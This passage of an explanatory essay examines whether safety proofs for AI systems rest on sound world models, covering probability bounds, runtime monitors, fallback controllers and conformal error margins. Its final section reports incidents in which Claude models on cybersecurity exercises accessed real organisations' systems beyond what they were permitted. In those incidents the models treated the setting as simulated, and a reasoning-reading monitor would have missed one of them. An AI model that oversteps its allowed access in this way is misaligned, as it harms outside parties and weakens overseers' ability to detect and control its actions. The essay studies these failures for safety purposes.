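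A reader of her post pointed out that the system might also answer some questions faster than others, or use more electricity on some. If its operators can distinguish 1,024 delays, each answer can carry another 10 bits, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The proof of uniqueness would still be correct, because it covers only the content of the answer and not when it arrives. The developers of seL4 found the same gap in their confidentiality proof. Operators could close the timing channel by releasing every answer after exactly one hour, but differences in electricity use could still carry information.

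If the model included a clause that anything else may happen, to cover unknown harms, a verifier that applied the clause would have to reject every system, because "anything else" includes disasters. The people who write the list of relevant quantities therefore have to judge where to end it.

### One in a million plus one in a hundred

Nobody can be certain that a model is sound, so an honest estimate of the risk has to include that doubt. Let H be the event that the AI system causes the harm, and let S be the event that coverage and recognition both hold. Either S is true or it isn't, so

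P(H) = P(H and S) + P(H and not S).

When S is true, the verifier's bound applies to the real world, so the first term is at most ε. The second term cannot be larger than the probability that S is false. Therefore

P(H) ≤ ε + P(not S).

Suppose the verifier has proved a bound ε of one in a million, and the engineers think there is a one in a hundred chance that their model is unsound. The total is 0.000001 + 0.01, or 0.010001. Spending another year improving the proof until ε is one in a billion would reduce the total to 0.010000001, while spending that year halving the doubt about the model would reduce it to 0.005001.

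The proof may still have been worthwhile. If the system without it had a 5 percent chance of causing the harm even in a sound model, the same sum would have been 6 percent, and the proof reduces it to 1 percent. But once ε is well below the probability that the model is wrong, further work on the proof barely reduces the sum.

Even a good model can leave a one in a hundred doubt about whether a system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar allowance for model error in a footnote. They calculate that if the model has a chance of at most δ of going wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>. If δ is 1 in 100,000 and there are 1,000 steps, this minimum is about 99 percent. They therefore knew that a proof about a model does not guarantee that the real system is safe, although they gave no method for finding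 δ.

The formula P(H) ≤ ε + P(not S) gives an upper limit and not an estimate, because an unsound model does not always lead to harm. Thule's model was wrong and no war followed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a fuller version of the calculation for scientific reports about catastrophic risks. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the report's argument is sound:

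P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) given that the report's argument is sound (A). In one example, a report puts that probability at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The reader's overall estimate should still be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

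The same correction applies to the one-in-a-million guarantee. If an unsound model leads to harm only 1 time in 100, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the proved bound. For the possibility of an unsound model to add less than one in a million to the risk, fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsound models would have to lead to harm. An engineer would need a reason to believe that, and the proof does not provide one.

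### Which errors does a proof remove?

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. They suggest that a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations is not an unreasonable guess, based partly on how often hospital staff get drug doses wrong. An argument with 30 such steps would have a 3 percent chance of containing a mistake. Checking the proof by machine would remove nearly all of that risk. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the model is inadequate, the total chance of a flaw would fall from about 4 percent to about 1 percent. This is a large improvement, but nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the theory and model.

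Experts make errors in models even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists understood the underlying theory and knew about lithium-7, but, as with the moon at Thule, they left its contribution out of their model. Lithium-7 turned out to supply most of the energy.

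Another example is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. It argued that collisions there could not destroy the Earth, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth was still here. Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote the 2024 framework paper, and Nick Bostrom noticed that anyone who checks is bound to find their own planet intact, however often other planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is much weaker evidence than it looks. The machine had been running for five years by the time they repaired the argument. They still found a very small risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

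Very small probabilities should therefore make a reader more suspicious of the argument behind them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The disaster may well be that unlikely, but no argument is reliable enough to justify the figure.

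Ord and colleagues add that conservative estimates are not enough, because choosing the most pessimistic values in a model protects against errors in those values but not against anything the model leaves out. Over-approximation goes further, since it can also allow for many kinds of behaviour, but it still applies only to what somebody has put into the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models partly by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down. This is true, and a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one. But it doesn't justify putting the risk at one in a million. A developer who has only tested a system would not normally claim a risk that low, and so has less false confidence to correct.

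The other argument is that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system could succeed with a model that covers a single plan and correct it along the way, whereas the verifier's model has to cover everything that might go wrong. An AI system can also cause an accident without any plan.

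### Several models at once

Engineers can reduce the doubt by proving the system safe in more than one model, because the guarantee then holds if any one of them is sound. As with spare computers, this helps most when the models' errors are independent. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason. They praise a study of the Large Hadron Collider that first argued any black holes would evaporate, and then explained why the Earth would probably survive even if they did not.

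Independent models are hard to get, as the Eastport panel's plan for several simulators showed. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and half of that chance comes from something both teams overlooked because they read the same textbooks. The chance that both models are unsound is then about 1 in 200, so adding the second model only halves the risk.

A single model can also represent uncertainty about its own probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model so that it can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action instead of just one, which mathematicians call *imprecise probability*. Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro, doubted that ordinary probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events such as existential risks, and suggested planning for the worst case in the set.

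The radar shows what this would mean in practice. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack on a given night, and an attack always produces a certain pattern of echoes. Nobody knows how often something harmless produces the same pattern, so the model allows any probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. The pattern appears. At the low end of the range, the chance that it is an attack is

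0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.00001) ≈ 91 percent.

At the high end it is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 1 percent.

"Between 1 and 91 percent" is an honest answer, but it would not have helped the officers in Colorado much in deciding whether to worry. The range is also reliable only if its endpoints are correct. If harmless objects produced the pattern on one night in ten, the true chance of an attack would be about 0.1 percent, far below that range.

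According to Ammann, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich made this objection in general form, arguing that nobody can prove safety in an open world because the proof would depend on a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. She answered that a specification can name particular states the system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, instead of capturing safety as a whole. This makes the specification easier to write, but the model still has to include everything that could overload the line.

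### Putting a number on the error

Engineers can try to measure how far a model's predictions are from reality instead of assuming that the model covers everything. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest thing to simulate, and the engineers modeled it with three imaginary springs. The robot learned to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the error that the springs introduced.

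Such a limit would be useful because its effect on safety is easy to calculate. Suppose that, at every step, the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most δ. Imagine replacing the real world with the model one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of a violation by at most δ, so after n steps

P(violation in the world) ≤ ε + nδ.

This improves on a bare probability that the model is unsound, because a slightly wrong model now weakens the guarantee only slightly. But the model must still be very accurate. Over 1,000 steps, an error of one in a million per step adds up to 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the proved bound of one in a million. Keeping the total added error below one in a million would require an error below one in a billion per step.

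Researchers are working towards models with limits of this kind, including the simplified models behind the 2026 proposal for foundation world models. ARIA has been funding a modelling language that can combine ordinary and imprecise probabilities, so that a model of a power grid could give exact odds for a worn-out transformer and only a range for the weather. But the formula applies only if δ holds in every state the system might reach. Engineers can measure δ in the states they have observed, but for the others they have to rely on the model again.

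## Can a world model be tested before people depend on it?

The missile defence would have had to work in its first battle, but most AI systems can start small. A company can try one in a single warehouse, watch it every day, correct its mistakes and expand slowly, much as AT&T made its telephone network reliable by using it to carry calls. Developers may therefore be able to collect the evidence from real use that Parnas thought SDI could never have.

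In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in safety-critical systems, explain how much confidence a gradual start can provide. An airliner may have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Testing alone can't show this, because a billion hours is about 115,000 years, and n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n. But if engineers have studied the design and are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults, n hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10n will also pass without one. With that confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin flying a new type of aircraft that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year. If the first year's flights are free of failures, they justify the second year's, and so on.

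The method needs that initial confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can get it by examining a machine-learning system, because nobody understands its inner workings well enough, and they call guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". Still, a proof based on a careful world model might supply some of that confidence, a more modest use than guaranteeing safety. The method also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the safety engineer Philip Koopman's criticism that the first users run a greater risk than later ones.

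### Telephones and wars

The examples from the 1980s help to sort the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind, though their paper does not use them. Managing deliveries resembles running a telephone network, because an AI system makes thousands of decisions a day, and a bad one makes a lorry late and brings a complaint within hours. Screening orders for DNA is more like a war, because one wrong approval could start an epidemic that nobody could undo. An AI system that designs ways to stabilise the climate, another of their examples, would also be hard to test beforehand, because there is only one climate to try its designs on.

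Some systems belong in both groups. Suppose an AI system has controlled a power grid for 3,000 days without a blackout. That is good evidence about ordinary days, but a storm that comes on average once in 20 years has about a two in three chance of not occurring in that time. Years of careful supervision also do not help the operators with a fault that can spread across the grid in seconds.

Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking lesser claims as well as the vital ones. If a self-driving car should always keep a metre away from pedestrians, its makers can count how often it comes closer and investigate before it hits anyone. This works for accidents with common precursors. It would not have revealed lithium-7's contribution before the Castle Bravo test. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that learning from failures does not suit irreversible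 risks.

### Watching the model

The supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have a more specific plan for real use, which is to keep checking the world model while the system runs. The component that does this is a *runtime monitor*. Take the machine from the previous section, whose model puts its temperature below 50 degrees and which has a part that melts at 60:

1. The world model states which observations it allows next, in this case any temperature below 50.
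2. A sensor reports the real temperature.
3. The monitor compares the two. A reading of 48 fits the model, and a reading of 53 does not.
4. After a mismatch, the monitor takes control away from the AI system and gives it to a *fallback controller*, a simpler program that engineers have checked thoroughly.
5. The fallback controller brings the machine to a safe state, perhaps by cutting the power, and people look for the error in the model.

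Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching a system off can be unsafe, since a moving car still needs steering. They therefore want a trustworthy backup suited to each use.

An over-approximate model is easy to monitor because it is supposed to allow everything that can happen, so one accurate reading outside it proves it wrong. But the more the model allows, the fewer readings can contradict it, and a model that allows every temperature would never trigger the fallback.

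The fallback controller can also make the original proof easier. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement called black-box simplex, in which the verifier only has to show that, over at least the next two steps, the fallback controller could still rescue the situation, rather than that the AI system will always be safe.

Suppose a car approaching a wall at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop. It makes a decision every tenth of a second and covers 1.4 metres in each step. At 25 metres from the wall, two more steps would leave 22.2 metres, so the AI system may keep driving. One step later, at 23.6 metres, two more steps would leave only 20.8 metres, which is too short to stop. The fallback controller therefore takes over at the next step, with 22.2 metres left, and stops in time. This check doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI system would do for the rest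 of the journey. But it relies on the 21-metre stopping distance, which comes from the world model. On the icy road in the earlier example, the car would need 105 metres, so the switch would come more than 80 metres too late unless a monitor had already detected the ice.

Operators can also limit how long they rely on any one proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running the system for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A rule like this would have prevented the failure at Dhahran, because if the crew had restarted the Patriot's computer every eight hours, the range gate would never have shifted by more than about 20 percent.

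Short periods help because each one starts from fresh measurements. In the earlier example, where an uncertainty of 1 centimetre doubled every second, measuring again every three seconds would keep it from exceeding 8 centimetres. Short periods do not help with errors in the model itself, because new measurements do not remove them. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong at each step, ten periods of 100 steps have the same total risk as one period of 1,000 steps, unless somebody finds and corrects errors between periods.

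### Two seconds to stop

A monitor and a fallback controller can prevent an accident only under certain conditions:

- The mismatch between model and world affects something that the sensors measure.
- Detecting it, switching over and recovering take less time in total than the harm takes to arrive.
- A safe state is still within reach.

An accident in Arizona on 18 March 2018 shows how the times add up. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the sequence of labels that the car's software gave her:

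| Seconds before impact | Label |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Other |
| 4.2 | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

Because the label kept changing, the software never worked out where she was going.

If the car was travelling at 70 km/h, with the same brakes and half-second reaction time as in the earlier example, it would have needed about 37 metres to stop. At that speed, it covered 37 metres in 1.9 seconds. Any world model should rule out a vehicle turning into a bicycle, so a monitor could have treated the changing label as a mismatch. An alarm at the first change, 5.2 seconds before impact, would have left 3.3 seconds to spare.

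That monitor might also brake for every plastic bag that the software was unsure about. To avoid this, it could wait for a third change of label, which came at least 2.7 seconds before impact and would still have left 0.8 seconds to spare. If it had waited for the label "unknown" 1.5 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h. A designer has to choose the threshold before knowing which objects are people, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

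The necessary warning time depends on what the fallback has to do. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, a 2025 case study, set its monitor to raise an alarm a quarter of a second before failure. In the simulated flights, the warning signal peaked at about the right moment. A quarter of a second may be enough for a computer to change course, but not for a pilot to understand what is wrong.

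Other accidents do not meet the conditions. If a car's sensors miss a pedestrian, the model predicts an empty road and the sensor readings match. A DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous sequence may work exactly as its model predicts, and the first sign of a problem could be someone falling ill. Sometimes it is hard to tell which state is safe. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. The taxi should have stayed where it was, but its software could not determine that without a correct model of what was underneath. A missile defence under attack would have had no safe state, because switching it off would have let every warhead through.

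### If there is a guarantee, why watch?

Hatfield-Dodds, who had asked for a demonstration, objected in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that runtime monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

The verifier proves only that the system is safe if the world model is sound, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model is unsound. A commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI argued that proofs about each component confine any remaining error to the world model or the specification. This makes monitoring more useful, because people know where to look. Dalrymple and colleagues already counted verification during operation as part of the approach before critics objected.

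The earlier sum shows how much a monitor can contribute. With a proved bound ε of one in a million and a 1 in 100 chance that the model is unsound, the limit on the risk was just over 1 in 100. Let F be the event that the monitor and fallback fail to prevent the harm. If the fallback does no damage of its own when the model is sound,

P(H) ≤ ε + P(not S) × P(F | not S).

If they fail in 1 of every 10 cases where the model is unsound, the limit falls tenfold, to 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 1,000.

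But the "1 in 10" is an estimate of how well the monitor copes with errors that nobody has identified. Engineers can test the monitor only against errors they invent, so these tests have the same weakness as simulation. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right to object to the word "guaranteed", because a system whose safety depends on that estimate may be very safe without being guaranteed safe. The commenter who defended the proofs also thought the word was a misnomer if the approach is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

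### Error bounds from past data

*Conformal prediction* is a popular statistical method for estimating how wrong a world model usually is without relying on the model's own confidence estimates. It works even if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Suppose engineers have recorded the size of the error in each of a model's 99 predictions, and the 90th smallest is 12 centimetres. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being no more than 12 centimetres. The engineers can therefore draw a margin of 12 centimetres around the next prediction and expect the truth to fall inside it 90 percent of the time. A bad model would have larger errors and get a wider margin, but the truth would still have a 90 percent chance of falling inside it.

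Every place in the ranking is equally likely if the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change any probabilities. Successive draws from a well-mixed bag of marbles are exchangeable, but traffic counts from before and after a new bridge opens are not, because the bridge changes where people drive.

Even with exchangeable data, showing that a risk is very small takes a lot of data. A margin that fails at most once in a million needs at least 999,999 past errors, because with fewer, the chance that the new error exceeds them all is more than one in a million. The percentage is also an average over situations, so a 90 percent margin might hold 99 percent of the time on an empty road and half the time in a crowd.

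Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested a world model's error margins on data that were not exchangeable. The trained model predicts, in an abstract numerical form, what a robot arm's camera will show next. They used 192 recorded steps in which a real arm picked, pushed or folded things, and the model made larger errors when the arm made larger movements. They set 90 percent margins using data in which small movements were common, then checked them on data in which large movements were common, keeping the model and the physics the same.

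| Shift towards large movements | Ordinary margins held | Reweighted margins held |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% |

Under the strong shift, a change in the robot's habits was enough to make margins that should have failed 10 percent of the time fail 45 percent of the time.

The last column shows a remedy, which is to weight past errors to match the new mix of movements. If large movements made up 5 percent of the old data and will make up 50 percent from now on, each past error from a large movement should count ten times. Mittal and Gupta estimated these weights by training a simple program to tell old movements from new ones, so they could correct the margins before seeing how the new movements turned out. Under the strong shift, the weighting left 500 past errors with only as much information as about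 73 equally weighted ones. When they capped the weights at 5 to reduce this loss, the margins held only 83.8 percent of the time.

This result is encouraging for a restricted problem. The experiment changed the mix of recorded movements but did not let a new controller run the arm, and its margins cover only one step ahead. The method also requires every kind of new situation to have appeared in the old data, because otherwise there are no past errors to weight. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that such methods have been hard to use in practice because it is difficult to measure how far the mix has changed when each situation has many variables.

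Simply introducing an AI system can also change the mix. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this happening to a robot that moves among other agents. Engineers record how the others behave around the robot, calculate a safety margin and add it to the robot's controller. The robot then moves differently, so the others respond differently and the recordings no longer match their behaviour. The engineers can record again, but each new margin changes the behaviour it was based on.

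One way to break the circle is to limit each change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin in proportion to how much the controller has changed. If people shift their paths by at most 2 metres for each metre per second of change in the robot's speed, a change of 0.1 metres per second requires an extra 20 centimetres. The calculation is sound, but the 2-metre limit is an assumption about how people react, so it is part of a world model that somebody has to check. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) allows for a mismatch between the real surroundings and a learned model of them, and shows safe behaviour in a simulator under several kinds of change.

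Some monitors do not assume exchangeable data. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests the model's predictions directly, one step at a time, and accumulates the evidence against them. This is like betting against the model. Suppose the model gives an event a 10 percent chance at each step, and the monitor starts with an imaginary pound and bets as if the chance were 50 percent. Its money grows fivefold when the event happens and shrinks to five ninths when it does not. If the model is right, these bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 in 100, so a monitor that raises the alarm at £100 will rarely do so by mistake, however long it runs.

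The evidence takes time to build up. If the true chance is 50 percent, the monitor needs roughly nine observations to reach £100. That is fast enough for a warehouse that reports every hour and has days to correct a mistake, but a car that gets one informative observation per second would have crashed by then. The limit of 1 in 100 also applies only to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is right about situations that have not come up.

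A monitor should also be independent of what it monitors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studies forecasting programs that keep learning while they run and test their own errors to detect changes. The test assumes exchangeable data, but the errors depend on one another and on the learning, so the assumption fails.

### Asking less of the model

Another approach is to choose conditions so narrow that a simple model is enough. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may operate its *operational design domain*. For a self-driving car, this might be dry motorways in daylight. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes narrower "micro" domains, each with its own safety device. Its example is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph." The device needs only a radar, the brakes and a model of how a car slows down, and engineers can write and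 check its software by conventional methods. The AI system does the driving, and the device overrides it when a collision is close.

The device can work without inferring what pedestrians intend or even identifying objects. But it may brake hard when an earlier, gentler response would have been enough, and it does nothing about other dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a government study that sorted accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

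They would therefore add devices for other micro-domains and a detector that chooses between them. The detector would probably need machine learning, although telling a motorway from a city street is much easier than driving. They would also put a second AI system between the driving system and the emergency brake. If the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to run over it, the emergency brake would stop the car violently at the last moment. A more cautious system with its own, simpler model could have changed lanes earlier. Nobody has to prove this second system safe, because its task is to make emergency braking rare.

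People can also change the surroundings to fit the model. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise cyclists. An AI system can fly a drone on any path inside an empty block of airspace, while an ordinary navigation system checks the drone's position and turns it back at the edge. McCarthy's airport closed its airspace for the same reason.

All of this works only while the system stays in its domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, states that acting outside the domain cancels every guarantee that depends on the domain. The domain can include rules as well as physical limits. For example, a hospital may forbid a robot to cross a crowded corridor even when the robot is able to.

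In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for using AI safely instead of trying to make safe AI. Their approach and guaranteed-safe AI both rely on a simple, trusted component that can overrule a system nobody understands, and differ mainly in how much of the world that component has to model. Limiting it to a narrow domain works much better for cars and drones than for general-purpose assistants, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that when AI does most of the work, checking it will probably require more AI.

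### An exercise connected to the real world

Testers can also be wrong about the environment in which a test runs. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises against fictional targets, which an outside partner had built. Every set of instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

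The testers in these exercises assumed that nothing the models did could reach a real system. That assumption is much like the coverage premise in a safety proof, although nobody had tried to prove the exercises safe with a formal world model. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. The testers' assumption was unusually easy to monitor, because a program could have tried to contact an outside address before each run and cancelled the exercise if it got an answer.

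The models also received plenty of evidence that the connection was real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. In one experiment, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11 percent of replays, and in about 88 percent when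 the signs of reality were stronger, but its actions did not change significantly. It mostly stopped when told outright that it was acting on the real internet. A different model realised during its original run that the situation was real and stopped, but it carried on in most of the replays. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

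An AI system's own view of its surroundings is therefore a poor substitute for a monitor, and a monitor that relies on that view can fail in the same way. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that operate during the run and can block actions caught the behaviour reliably. Fast detection also matters, since one of the incidents happened in January and nobody found it until August.

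Dalrymple and colleagues worried that an AI system might behave well only because it recognised a test. Here the models did harm in the real world while describing the situation as a test. Both problems make behaviour in tests weak evidence about behaviour in use. When Anthropic recreated the Claude Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about making predictions from these figures. Its tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and thinks that other gaps probably remain.
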